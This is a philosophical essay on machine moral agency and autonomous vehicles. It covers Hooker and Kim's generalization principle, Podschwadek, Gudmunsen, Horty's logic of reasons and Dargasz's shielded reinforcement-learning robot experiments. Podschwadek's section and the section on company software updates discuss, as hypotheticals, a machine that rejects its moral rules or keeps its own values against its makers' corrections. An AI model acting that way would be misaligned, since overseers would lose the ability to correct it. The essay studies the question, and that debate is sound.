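Most of the argument concerns the second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases "in which a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that good moral judgment doesn't use general principles, because it always responds to the particular case. Other philosophers accept principles but think nobody can apply them without already having good judgment.

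Traffic rules work much as McDowell would expect. "Never cross a solid centre line" is a good rule until a fallen branch blocks the lane, so the engineers add an exception for obstructions. Then somebody has to decide whether a slow cyclist or a funeral procession counts as an obstruction. If the objection is correct, no list of rules would ever give a car moral judgment. There would always be some street where any decent driver could see that following the rules was wrong, though the objection doesn't establish how common such streets are.

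The premise about machines is weaker. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine that learns from examples can form its own principles, and a machine that emulated a human brain wouldn't need a written list of principles either. Purves and his co-authors reply that their claims, if true, apply to all future machines as well as current ones. That is correct, but it doesn't make the claims more likely to be true.

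I think the argument depends on an ambiguity in "codifiable". McDowell may be right that morality can't be captured in a list of principles that a person could write out and apply mechanically, but a trained network doesn't need such a list. Every machine does need a code in the broader sense of a finite program, but McDowell gives no reason to think that a program couldn't match good judgment. Driving, too, is a skill that people can't fully put into words. Nobody has written down everything a good driver can tell from the way a cyclist holds their shoulders, yet networks trained on recorded driving pick up a fair amount of it. So the objection has some force against a car that runs on written rules, but not much against one that learned to drive from examples.

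Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other objection would apply even to a machine that always gave the right answer. They distinguish three kinds of mistake. A car makes an empirical mistake if it takes a crouching child for a bin bag, and a practical mistake if it rightly decides to brake but brakes too late. It makes a genuine moral mistake if it sees the child, is fully in control and squeezes past anyway to save time. They accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a hypothetical human soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time, where it seems perverse to prefer the soldier.

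They answer that the weapon still wouldn't act for the right reasons, because it doesn't treat anything *as* a reason. Treating a fact as a reason takes some attitude, such as a belief that the fact counts in favour of an act, and they think machines have no such attitudes. They compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every law of war without grasping why it matters whether he kills civilians. Most of us would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers, even if its record was spotless. A principle of just war theory supports this unease by requiring soldiers to fight with the right intention.

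*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* rejects the argument, and takes its conclusion to be that using autonomous weapons is impermissible even if they decide as well as humans do. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow that other considerations, such as a large enough reduction in mistakes, could outweigh their objection. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers often act for bad reasons, so a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason may be preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. This reply works at least as well for cars, because some drivers pass cyclists too closely out of anger, and a car can't act out of anger.

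The objection that machines can't act for moral reasons is weaker for driving than for war. We don't ask whether a taxi driver gives way to pedestrians out of respect for them or to keep his licence. Passengers might accept a sociopathic bus driver with a perfect record, though they might worry about what he would do in situations his record doesn't cover. That worry seems to me the best practical ground for caring about a driver's reasons. Someone who gives cyclists room because they are easily hurt will also give room to a man on a mobility scooter, while a car that learned to give room to things shaped like bicycles may not. That is a reason to test the car on mobility scooters. If it passes, the only objection left is that it deserves no moral credit for its driving.

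### Hooker and Kim's argument that autonomous machines are ethical

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that machines can't act for reasons. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, claim that a machine could, and that if it did, it could not act unethically. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, both of Carnegie Mellon University, complain that engineers treat autonomy as mere independence. They compare this to a child who says that 2 + 2 is 5 and defends the answer as his autonomous choice. Their argument has four steps:

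1. An act is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. An agent's reasons can explain an act only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. So autonomous acts cannot be unethical.

The first step relies on the idea that an action has two explanations. If a man holds his breath, a biologist can explain this by what happens in his nerves and muscles. We can also explain it by his reasons, because he has hiccups, finds them annoying and has heard that holding one's breath stops them. The hiccups have only the biological explanation, so they aren't an action. A mosquito's bite isn't an action either, since it would be unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito reasoned about whether to bite. Hooker and Kim adopt this view partly because it leaves room for action even if physical causes determine everything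 we do. A machine could therefore act even if its circuits determined its behaviour, provided that we could also reasonably explain that behaviour by the machine's reasons.

The man's reasons don't have to be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain why he held his breath. Hooker and Kim get from coherence to ethics through what they call the universality of reason. If I take certain facts to justify my act, I have to accept that the same facts would justify it for anyone else. This leads to their generalization principle, which requires that an agent be able to believe, without being irrational, that its reasons for an act are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way.

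Suppose a driver in a traffic jam uses the hard shoulder because it is faster. If everyone in the jam did the same for the same reason, the shoulder would jam too and no longer be faster, so her reason fails the test. A doctor who uses the shoulder to reach a crash victim passes, because so few drivers have that reason that the shoulder would stay clear. Hooker and Kim apply the same test to lying. Lying whenever it is convenient fails, because nobody would believe anyone if everyone did it. Anne Frank's family was hiding from the Nazis, and office workers told the Nazi police that they didn't know where. Hooker and Kim think this lie passes, because it would have kept the secret even if everyone with the same reason had lied and the police had believed none of them.

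Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, an earlier paper, also state the principle in logical notation. They call a conditional decision of the form "if reasons *C* apply, do *A*" an action plan. An agent *a*'s plan passes only if

◇P( *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*( *C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*) ) )

The part beginning with ∀*x* means that everyone who has reasons *C* does *A*. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can believe without irrationality that". For the driver on the hard shoulder, *C*(*a*) includes the fact that the shoulder is faster. She can't rationally believe that it would still be faster if everyone with her reasons used it, so her plan fails. Hooker and Kim like this form because programmers also write instructions as "if these conditions hold, do this".

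### The self-driving ambulance

The main difficulty in using the test is deciding what the agent's reasons are. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren and lights in medical emergencies. Its designer also wants it to carry non-urgent patients faster, so she adds a long list of instructions, each for one pair of places at one time of day. The example is theirs, but I made up the places in the table below.

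| Instruction | If every ambulance followed it | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the siren in a medical emergency | Drivers would still make way | Yes |
| Use the siren for a non-urgent trip from Elm Street to the clinic between 9 and 10 am, if it is faster | Drivers would hardly notice, because such trips are rare | Yes |
| Use the siren for any non-urgent trip, if it is faster | Drivers would learn to ignore sirens, so the siren would save no time | No |

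A city with 50 pick-up points has 2,450 possible trips between them, so it would need 58,800 instructions to cover each trip at each hour of the day. If its ambulances make 100 non-urgent trips a day, the average instruction applies less than once a year. Each instruction easily passes the test, but together they cause 36,500 needless siren runs a year.

Hooker and Kim conclude that the designer has to test the real reason for the act "in full generality". The instructions all follow from the plan to use the siren whenever it is faster, not from anything special about Elm Street, and that plan fails. Their earlier paper shows how to find the general plan behind a particular act. In their example, a human ambulance driver uses his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss and the traffic is heavy. They ask whether he would also use it if he were late to pick up his children because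 the engine wouldn't start. If he would, his real reason is that he is late for something important and can get away with using the siren, which he couldn't if every ambulance driver did the same.

This matters when checking a vehicle's software, because a company could tune its cars junction by junction, with an innocent explanation for each change, and end up with a fleet that consistently puts speed ahead of cyclists' safety. But the reasons in the example belong to the designer. The earlier paper explicitly treats the programmer as the agent, and its question is which rules she can ethically put into a machine. The ambulance would become an agent only if it formed such plans and tested them itself.

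### Why a network's output is not a reason

Many vehicles rely on neural networks, and Hooker and Kim hold that the output of a robot's network is a cause of its behaviour but not a reason for it. They give the example of a man who avoids a bridge where he had a serious accident. If he thinks "Crossing makes me nervous, and I don't like being nervous", he has a reason, even if the bridge is perfectly safe. If he just finds himself taking another route without thinking about why, his memory of the accident is only a cause. Similarly, a network's output of "siren on" makes an ambulance sound its siren without providing a reason that anyone could test.

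A designer can give an ambulance the plan "use the siren if the network's output is to use it", but to test this plan she would have to work out what would happen if every ambulance followed the network, which is difficult when she can't see how the network chooses. Hooker and Kim therefore think that the networks in a truly autonomous machine must supply reasons along with choices. The machine must also be able to run this test itself. The ambulance would have to work out that drivers would ignore sirens if every ambulance misused them, which takes well-founded beliefs about how people behave but not sympathy or any other feeling.

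Human brains are also networks of neurons, and on Hooker and Kim's own account, something can have a physical cause and be done for a reason. So a network causing the behaviour doesn't rule out a reason. Hooker and Kim also need to claim that we can't reasonably attribute reasons to the network, which is less obvious than it is for the mosquito. If a car waits behind a cyclist whenever, and only when, passing would endanger her, we can quite naturally explain the waiting by the danger. We could even test the car the way Hooker and Kim question the ambulance driver, by changing one condition at a time and seeing what it does.

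But that method reveals only which facts the car's behaviour depends on. A thermostat's behaviour depends on the temperature, but nobody thinks it has considered whether the room ought to be warmer. Adding a component that printed a reason after each manoeuvre wouldn't be enough either, because the printed reason might have had no influence on the choice. Hooker and Kim need a machine whose reasons help to determine what it does, so that it drops a plan when it finds that the reasons for the plan don't hold up.

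### If wrongdoing is not action, whom can we blame?

Hooker and Kim accept that, on their view, unethical behaviour isn't an exercise of agency. They use this to explain why it is acceptable to stop a thief. If a robot grabs a man's arm as he reaches for someone's phone, it doesn't violate his autonomy, because the theft isn't an autonomous act. But they then need to explain how we can blame the thief, since we don't blame people for hiccups, which aren't an exercise of agency either.

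They could answer that the thief is still an agent because he is *capable* of action, just as a person with hiccups is. We would then blame him for not using that capacity, much as we blame a lorry driver who falls asleep at the wheel. This fits their description of ethics as a call to exercise one's capacity for autonomous action.

Hooker and Kim's argument doesn't fit many wrongdoers, though. An embezzler may plan for two years, set up false companies and rehearse her answers to the auditors. Her reasons explain her behaviour well enough that a detective who discovers them can predict her next move. But they fail the generalization principle, because if everyone in her position stole, no firm would leave its accounts open to people like her. Hooker and Kim seem to use "coherent" in two senses. The second step of their argument is plausible only if coherent reasons are those that make an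 agent's behaviour intelligible, which is all that explanation requires. The third step requires the stronger sense, in which reasons are coherent only if everyone could act on them at once.

The embezzler may think her theft is wrong and do it for the money. Her reason then explains what she did, but she doesn't claim that it justifies the theft, so she doesn't contradict herself. They would probably say that she does, because by taking her reasons to justify the theft she takes them to justify it for everyone. That may be true if she thinks the theft is justified. Henry Sidgwick made a related complaint about Kant in the nineteenth century. He argued that Kant sometimes used "freedom" to mean the ability to choose between right and wrong, which people must have if we are to blame them, and sometimes to mean acting rationally, so that only good acts were free.

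The principle also permits some things that are plainly wrong. If every car squeezed past cyclists to save its passenger six seconds, the passengers would still save that time, so the reason for squeezing past survives generalization. Hooker and Kim have a second principle, which forbids plans that one must rationally believe will interfere with another agent's plans, for instance by injuring her. But in the invented figures used earlier for the cyclist case, a narrow pass hits the cyclist 40 times in a million, so nobody has to believe that one such pass will injure anyone. Over ten million encounters, narrow passes would hit about 400 cyclists, and a version of the principle for groups forbids plans that are bound to interfere with someone, even if no particular victim can be identified. Waiting behind would still hit about 20, though, so it would violate that version too. Hooker and Kim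 allow interference that people have consented to, and cyclists may accept a small risk when they set out. Whether either plan is permitted then depends on how much risk they accept, which we can't determine from the coherence of the car's reasons.

Hooker and Kim hope that making machines truly autonomous will protect us from them. Suppose a machine can do everything they require but still deceives its passengers on one occasion. We could say that it wasn't truly autonomous on that occasion, but this wouldn't protect the passengers. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* offers a more practical approach. It argues that military robots will certainly make mistakes, so engineers have a reason to build ones that can understand when people blame them and respond appropriately. To respond with understanding, a robot would have to treat the mistake as something it had done, but Hooker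 and Kim's theory makes it hard to count an unethical act as the robot's own.

### Tonkens's dilemma

In 2009, Ryan Tonkens argued that a Kantian agent must be free to act immorally at least sometimes, whereas people who build ethical machines want machines that never do. White presents the challenge as a dilemma in *Autonomous Reboot*. If engineers fail to build a Kantian agent, they have a tool that will always need human direction. If they succeed, they have done wrong, because they made a rational being for their own purposes and so treated it merely as a means, which Kant forbids. They would also owe it respect and rights like those of human beings. Tonkens assumes that machine ethicists don't want to grant these, and he thinks that anyone who does has to explain why we should. By this argument, a robotaxi company that made its cars Kantian agents would wrong them by creating them merely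 as a means of transporting passengers.

White agrees with much of this. Some engineers propose to give a robot a "moral governor", a component that blocks forbidden acts, much as written rules in some cars reject paths that a network proposes. White thinks the phrase makes no sense in Kantian terms, because an agent governed by something else doesn't govern itself. But he rejects Tonkens's presumption against rights for machines. He argues that the right kind of machine would belong to the moral community, that we would have to grant it rights, and even that morality requires us to build such machines. Part of his case is historical. The Greeks called a city autonomous when its members lived by their own laws, and "person" originally meant a part in a play. White takes this to show that people have autonomy through a shared life rather than as isolated individuals, and he thinks a machine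 could have a part in that life.

He also compares engineers to parents, and I find this a better answer to the objection that making a Kantian machine is wrong in itself. People have always had children partly for their own purposes, such as working on the farm or keeping the family name alive. Parents don't treat their children *merely* as means if they bring them up to lead lives of their own. So whether the makers of a Kantian machine do wrong depends on how they treat it once it exists. The robotaxi company can't easily meet this standard, because it wants a car that goes wherever its passengers send it.

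### Podschwadek on endorsing the rules

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, explains more fully why a moral agent must be able to go wrong. He imagines a service robot called MU14 that works in a military facility and finds a doorway blocked by Frank, a large, slightly drunk colleague who refuses to move. MU14 has a built-in taser. Podschwadek describes its reasoning as three beliefs, two of which are about other beliefs:

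- Belief A: Using the taser on Frank would clear the doorway.
- Belief B: It would be morally wrong to do what belief A recommends.
- Belief C: It is good to accept belief B as a valid judgment on belief A.

MU14 leaves Frank alone. If it did so only because it feared being dismantled, it would be like Kant's shopkeeper. In Podschwadek's view, it deserves praise only if it holds belief C and so endorses the moral rule as a reason in itself. He doesn't think this requires consciousness, and he admits that people seldom go through all these steps. We mostly act from habit, but we can review the rules we learned as children and give up any we can't justify.

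If MU14 can endorse moral rules, it can also reject them. Podschwadek thinks a clever machine might soon find reasons to, because human moral rules are incomplete and sometimes conflict. It might try to improve the rules, or improvise when they didn't cover a case. It might also conclude that they cannot guide action and stop caring about morality. A machine that could only follow its moral rules would be safe, but it would be good only "in the sense that a sharp knife is a good knife".

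For Hooker and Kim, a machine that turned against morality would no longer be acting. Podschwadek thinks it would still be acting, though badly, so we could blame it. I think he is right, but he may make too much of the power to do wrong. Many drivers could never bring themselves to endanger a child to save a minute, and we don't admire them less for it. Podschwadek could reply that these drivers refuse because of what they care about, while the machine he calls a sharp knife refuses because somebody programmed its moral rules to override everything else. But then what matters is the ability to examine the rules, which Sparks describes as stepping back from one's goals, and a machine could do that regularly without ever breaking them.

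Its makers couldn't count on that, though. Podschwadek suggests that society might accept the risk, as it accepts the risk of flying, or that governments might require makers to prevent the machine from reviewing its moral rules. He doubts that engineers could block only this part of a sophisticated reasoner's thinking. Today's cars don't raise the problem, because he thinks they only carry information and have no beliefs of the relevant kind to review. Most people would probably be happy to keep it that way, since a good tool is roughly what passengers want from a car.

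### Can a designed machine own its values?

Engineers who wanted an obedient MU14 could install belief C along with belief B. The robot would then endorse its moral rules because the engineers had designed it to. Podschwadek could also require the robot to endorse belief C, but the engineers could install that endorsement too. This leads to the objection that a designed machine can never act on values of its own, because its designers chose its values.

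In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) examines this objection and the theories of autonomy behind it. Some philosophers think that an agent is autonomous if its acts fit its considered values, and others that it is autonomous if it responds to reasons in the right way. Both conditions concern what the agent is like now, so a machine could meet them whatever its origins. Alfred Mele invented a case to show that origins matter too. Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work. Her colleague Beth is less industrious and enjoys a varied life. Their dean, unhappy about this, hires scientists who secretly give Beth Ann's values while leaving her able to think and choose as before. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully approves of her new life. Many readers feel that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although they now have the same values. If Beth lacks autonomy because of her history, a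 machine whose makers gave it all its values seems to lack it too.

Gudmunsen replies partly by defining design. He says someone designs a thing by intentionally making or altering it to have a function that explains much of what it does. Evolution isn't an agent with intentions, so it didn't design us. Scientists who changed one gene to protect a child against cancer wouldn't have designed her either, since that change would explain very little of her life. Dogs are a borderline case, because breeders shaped so much of their behaviour. A computer system's only function is the one its makers gave it, so it is plainly designed. Gudmunsen concludes that most designed systems aren't autonomous, but that some kinds of design could produce ones that are. He thinks the most promising method is to let artificial agents evolve until they respond to moral reasons, so that nobody chooses their values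 for them.

The objection is also weaker because Beth had values of her own, which the scientists destroyed, whereas a new machine has none to lose. It is more like a child, whose parents also give her values she didn't choose. We think those values become hers once she has had the chance to test them against her own experience and has kept some and dropped others. A machine might come to own its values in the same way, as long as its makers didn't fix the result in advance or undo it afterwards.

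Car companies routinely update the software in their cars. Suppose that after years of driving, a car had formed its own view of how much room to give a child on a bicycle. The next update could replace that view with the company's, as the scientists replaced Beth's values, and the car might endorse the new view just as firmly. The company would have to give up the power to correct the car in order to let it keep its own view, but a safety recall obliges the company to use that power.

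## Can reasoning with moral reasons be programmed?

If McDowell is right about moral codes, engineers will never finish listing the exceptions to "never cross a solid centre line". People don't seem to have such a list. A driver who steers over the line to miss a branch treats the line as a reason to stay in her lane and the branch as a stronger reason to leave it. The philosopher John Horty has turned this way of thinking into a formal logic, which a group in Saarbrücken, Germany, has used to control a simulated robot.

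### Horty's logic of reasons

In ordinary logic, new information never cancels a conclusion that already followed. Everyday reasoning is often defeasible, which means that the premises support the conclusion only tentatively and further information can defeat it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Defeasible Reasoning*). Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, but will drop that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. According to *The Logic of Reasons* (2018), Horty's theory adapts Reiter's default logic. Horty presented the theory in an article, *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), and developed it in a book (Horty 2012) as an account of how reasons combine to settle what someone ought to do.

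A theory of this kind has three parts, written ⟨*W*, *D*, <⟩. *W* is the set of background facts. *D* is a set of default rules of the form *X* → *Y*, meaning that the fact *X* is a reason for *Y*. The third part, <, is a priority order on the rules, where δ₁ < δ₂ means that δ₂ outranks δ₁. The order need not rank every pair of rules.

A reasoner has to choose which rules to act on, and Horty calls any selection of rules a scenario. Relative to a scenario, a rule is

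- triggered, if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the selected rules;
- conflicted, if the facts and those conclusions together contradict its own conclusion;
- defeated, if some triggered rule outranks it and has a conclusion that, given the facts, excludes its own;
- binding, if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is proper when it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. Someone who accepts a proper scenario has no grounds for adding or dropping a rule. Her duties are the conclusions of the rules in the scenario.

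A review of *Reasons as Defaults* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* illustrates the effect of ranking default rules with the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One rule leads from "Quaker" to "pacifist" and another from "Republican" to "not a pacifist". If the Quaker rule has priority, the only conclusion is that Nixon is a pacifist. Without a ranking, either rule could be applied without the other, and the logic does not determine which.

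### A robot at a bridge

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) applies the logic to a delivery robot in a grid world, a simulated map of squares. A narrow bridge joins two shores, and the robot must carry a package from the northern shore to the southern one as fast as it can. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it knocks that person into the water.

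Two facts matter morally. *B* means that a person is on the bridge, and *D* means that a person is drowning. Baum and colleagues give the robot two rules and a ranking:

δ₁: *B* → wait

δ₂: *D* → rescue

δ₁ < δ₂

These settle the robot's duty in every combination of the facts.

| Facts | Can the robot do both? | Binding rules | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | n/a | None | None, so it delivers the package |
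| *B* | n/a | δ₁ | Wait |
| *D* | n/a | δ₂ | Rescue |
| *B* and *D* | Yes | δ₁ and δ₂ | Wait and rescue |
| *B* and *D* | No | δ₂ | Rescue |

In the last row, the person on the bridge is blocking the way to the person in the water. The background facts then include ¬(wait ∧ rescue), meaning the robot can't do both. Two rules give four possible scenarios, and only one is proper.

| Rules selected | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
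|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | δ₁, δ₂ | None | δ₁ | δ₂ | No |
| δ₁ | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₁ | None | No |
| δ₂ | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | δ₁ | δ₂ | **Yes** |
| δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | None | No |

If the robot selects only the waiting rule, the rescue rule is still triggered because someone is still drowning. The rescue rule outranks the waiting rule and so defeats it. If the robot selects both, the rules together contradict the facts, so neither can bind.

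If the robot had no ranking, it could properly follow either rule alone, and Baum and colleagues have it pick one at random. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) supports this sort of choice in general terms, arguing that a sceptical reasoner, who holds back when norms conflict, would discard obligations too early. A robot that did nothing until it found a better reason would also let people drown, though a random choice may seem a poor way to decide who does.

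Baum and colleagues leave open whether rescuing first is right. They require only that the reasons the robot has support what it does, and they call such an act internally justified. An act is externally justified only if the reasons that really exist support it, and the logic can't guarantee that.

The method also needs far more computation as rules are added. The published procedure checks every scenario, and twenty rules would produce 1,048,576 scenarios. *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011) points out that each conflict may double the number of rival sets of conclusions, although efficient procedures exist for some special cases. A car that replans several times a second would need one of those procedures or a very short list of rules.

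### A solid line and a person in the road

The same logic fits the driver and the branch. Suppose a car is travelling beside a solid centre line (*L*) and a person is lying in its lane (*P*):

δ₁: *L* → stay in the lane

δ₂: *P* → keep clear of the person

δ₁ < δ₂

If the car detects the person from far enough away, it can stop in its lane. Both rules bind, and crossing the line would be wrong. If the car comes round a bend and the person is too close for it to stop, it cannot both stay in its lane and keep clear of them. The derivation is then the same as at the bridge, and the car has a duty to cross the line. Nobody had to write an exception for people lying in the road. The line rule also stays unchanged, so it binds again as soon as the car has passed.

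But this car would cross the line even with a lorry coming, because neither rule covers oncoming traffic. An engineer could add a third rule, that an oncoming vehicle is a reason to stay out of its lane. She would then have to rank that rule against the one about the person. No fixed ranking looks right, because it matters whether the lorry is 20 metres away or 200, and whether its driver can stop.

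Horty's article helps here because it covers theories in which the ranking of reasons is itself a conclusion of default reasoning. One rule could give the lorry priority when it is close, and another could give the person priority when it isn't. The article also covers reasons that cancel other reasons instead of outweighing them. If road workers have laid temporary markings, the old solid line no longer counts as a reason, so a driver who crosses it isn't overriding one. Horty uses the account to examine Dancy's case against general principles, which starts from the observation that a fact can be a reason in one case and not in another. This can also happen in a system made entirely of general rules, if some reasons can cancel others.

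The Saarbrücken robot uses only a fixed ranking. Even a flexible ranking would need somebody to decide what counts as "close", whereas a planner based on risk can treat the danger as increasing gradually as the gap shrinks.

### From duties to movements

The robot learns to deliver packages by reinforcement learning, receiving rewards for fast deliveries. It can move north, south, east or west, stay where it is, or pull someone out of an adjacent water square. "Rescue" is not itself one of these actions, so Baum and colleagues identify each duty with all the sequences of actions that would carry it out, and then look at how those sequences begin.

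In the blocked-bridge case, every sequence of moves that counts as a rescue begins with a step south, while the waiting rule permits any move except a step south. The robot detects the conflict because no first move satisfies both duties. If only one of the rules is binding, the robot is limited to the moves that rule permits. Engineers call this filter on the learner's options a shield. The robot then takes whichever permitted move its training favours.

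The shield works like a planner's hard limits, not like the weights in its cost function. It removes every move that the binding rules exclude, and delivery reward, however large, affects only the choice among the moves that remain.

Baum and colleagues also want the robot to learn its rules from experience, so it starts with none. A "moral judge", which could be a person or a program, watches the robot and intervenes when it does something impermissible. The judge states what the robot should have done and why. Suppose the robot walks past a drowning person. The judge reports "rescue, because someone was drowning", and the robot adds *D* → rescue to its rules. It might learn the waiting rule the same way. Later, at the blocked bridge, the robot has no ranking between the two rules and happens to wait. The judge repeats the first correction. The robot already has the rescue rule, so it just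 ranks that rule above every rule it acted on, which gives δ₁ < δ₂. From then on, it rescues first whenever the two rules conflict.

This is close to how adults correct children, and it needs much less from the judge than a complete moral code would. Its weakness is that a single correction fixes the ranking for every later conflict between those rules. Another judge might see the robot knock a frail man off the bridge to reach a strong swimmer, and object that it should have waited. The published procedure adds rankings but never removes them, so each rule would then outrank and defeat the other, and the robot would have neither duty in the situation both judges were trying to teach it about. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people may give inconsistent feedback, but leave the problem for later work.

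### Dargasz's experiments

For her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), Lisa Dargasz built and tested a version of the robot. She replaced the duty to wait with a duty not to push anyone off the bridge, and trained three neural networks. One delivers packages, one rescues people, and one estimates which moves would push someone off, so that the shield can block them. When the rescue duty binds, the rescue network takes full control. The judge, a program with both rules and their ranking already written into it, gave the robot feedback over 100 practice runs.

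She then ran 1,000 tests on a seven-by-seven grid. The robot delivered its package every time. Somebody fell into the water in 631 runs, and the robot carried out a rescue in all of them. It registered a conflict between its duties in 44 runs and pushed someone off the bridge 44 times. So it broke the lower-ranked rule only when the higher-ranked one required it, as the judge had taught it.

For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent using a method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which adds the moral rewards to the delivery reward and weights the moral ones heavily enough to take priority. In 1,000 runs, people fell into the water 874 times. The agent rescued all of them and pushed nobody. It saw more falls because it didn't hurry off to finish its delivery. It had learned that a person in the water survived long enough for it to pause one step while the bridge cleared, and that people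 always fell in at the same spot, so it went there early and waited.

Dargasz regards this as overfitting, meaning that the agent had learned the quirks of one simulation. The judge was assumed not to know how long a person could stay afloat, so rescuing at once was a reasonable policy. When she moved the dangerous spot, the reward-trained agent managed 61 rescues in the 791 runs where somebody fell in. Her own robot managed only 99 in 396, because its rescue network kept heading for the old spot. Its rules were unaffected, so she only had to retrain that network, while the other agent needed a new moral weight and complete retraining. Her design was therefore easier to repair, though this did not prevent the failed rescues.

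The 44 pushes happened because Dargasz counted only the quickest route as a rescue, so pausing for one step counted as a failure to rescue. If "rescue" had included every sequence of actions that reaches the person in time, the robot could have satisfied both duties by waiting a moment, and the logic would have found no conflict. The robot's hardest moral choice came partly from how its designer had defined "rescue", and the logic could not detect this.

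She then made the outcomes uncertain. A collision now knocked the person off the bridge half the time, and a person in the water had some chance of drowning at each step. The robot faced the dilemma from the start of every run.

| Chance of drowning per step | Rescues in 1,000 runs | Pushes in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 761 | 456 |
| 0.11 | 719 | 458 |
| 0.30 | 413 | 450 |

The robot rescued first at every probability tested. Dargasz considers this consistency a merit because an agent that compares expected rewards might switch policies between 0.10 and 0.11, a difference with no moral importance. At 0.30, however, the robot pushed people off the bridge more often than it completed a rescue, and most people would want it at least to consider waiting. She grants that such an increase could justify a different ranking if the probabilities reflected the real world, but the present design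 doesn't consider probabilities in its reasoning.

In another test, Dargasz trained the robot with a person always standing on the left of two bridges, then moved the person to the right one. The robot pushed people off 438 times in 1,000 runs and registered no conflicts, because the network meant to prevent this had never learned to associate the right bridge with danger. A car with a perfect rule about pedestrians could fail in the same way if its software didn't recognise when it was pushing past one.

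### When does a learning agent's behaviour count as moral?

Researchers often call both kinds of agent "moral", and it isn't obvious what the word adds. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), Aleks Knoks of the University of Luxembourg and Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen try to define it. They start from the usual view of reinforcement learning, in which reward represents the agent's own interest. A move is good for the agent if its reward is positive. It is right for the agent if it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward overall, even if the move's own reward is negative. They then extend this view to morality. On their account, the system needs a separate reward function for moral matters, and its behaviour is moral when it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward under that function.

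Requiring a separate function is useful because it stops designers from calling any well-behaved agent moral, but it doesn't test whether the function is any good. Knoks and Slavkovik also find that a moral reward is a poor substitute for moral reasons. The learner gets one number for each move, while there are usually several reasons for and against an act, and they differ in kind. In one of their examples, someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise was still a reason to go to dinner, and it explains why the friend is owed an apology. A single total for saving the child would not show the promise as a separate reason, so it could not explain the apology.

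Knoks and Slavkovik apply their analysis to three proposals. One, by Abel and colleagues, imagines an agent that doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, but can ask. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is. If the two are equally likely, the wrong act earns nothing and asking carries no penalty, the agent earns an average of 0.5 by baking at once, 1.5 by killing at once and 2 by asking first, so it asks. Knoks and Slavkovik credit the proposal with a "true" ethical reward, which gives the word "moral" something to refer to. But under that reward, the morally best act in one of the two cases is to kill three people. They also consider it incidental that the agent's policy is moral, because the agent asks on the grounds that asking earns the most reward.

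Noothigattu and colleagues taught a program to play the video game Pac-Man without eating ghosts. They inferred one policy from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, trained another to score points, and had a third component switch between them. Knoks and Slavkovik judge this program more harshly. The rewards behind the policy inferred from demonstrations mix game points with penalties for eating ghosts, so there is no distinct moral standard, and they see no principled basis for calling the behaviour moral. That seems right even though Pac-Man does spare the ghosts, because someone might want a player to avoid ghosts for reasons that have nothing to do with morality.

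The approach of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues does best. In the version that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, the agent has a separate reward function for each value and maximises them in order of importance, so it can accommodate different kinds of moral reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik object first that the order never varies, whereas a promise that matters less than a child's life may matter more than something else the child needs. They also object that the agent's own success is included among the ethical values and can outrank some of the others, so designers sometimes train the agent to put its task before morality.

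Knoks and Slavkovik say that an approach is more promising if it can explain why an act is right overall by citing the reasons for and against it, though they don't treat this criterion as decisive. They don't assess the Saarbrücken robot, but it does well by this criterion. Its record shows that it went south because someone was drowning, that there was also a reason not to, and which reason had priority. This explanation also describes what caused the act, since without the rescue rule the robot would have continued its delivery. Hooker and Kim wanted reasons that help determine what a machine does, rather than reasons printed afterwards, and this design supplies them. But the complaint about a fixed order of priority also applies to the robot.

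Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish asking why an act is right from asking why some fact is a reason at all. "Because someone was drowning" answers the first question. Answering the second would require saying something about suffering, or about what people owe each other, but the robot can only answer that the judge said so.

### What people still supply

People decide which facts the robot can register. Baum and colleagues attach labels such as *B* and *D* to each state of the simulated world, so the robot never has to work out that a shape in the water is a person in trouble, or that a new sort of fact might matter. People also supply the action types. Baum and colleagues assume that the robot already knows which moves begin a rescue, while Dargasz's networks learned this from rewards that she wrote by hand. Those rewards didn't quite match her judge's standard, which was to save whoever had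 fallen in first. The network learned to save whoever was nearest, so its action could differ from the one the judge required even when both used the same reasons.

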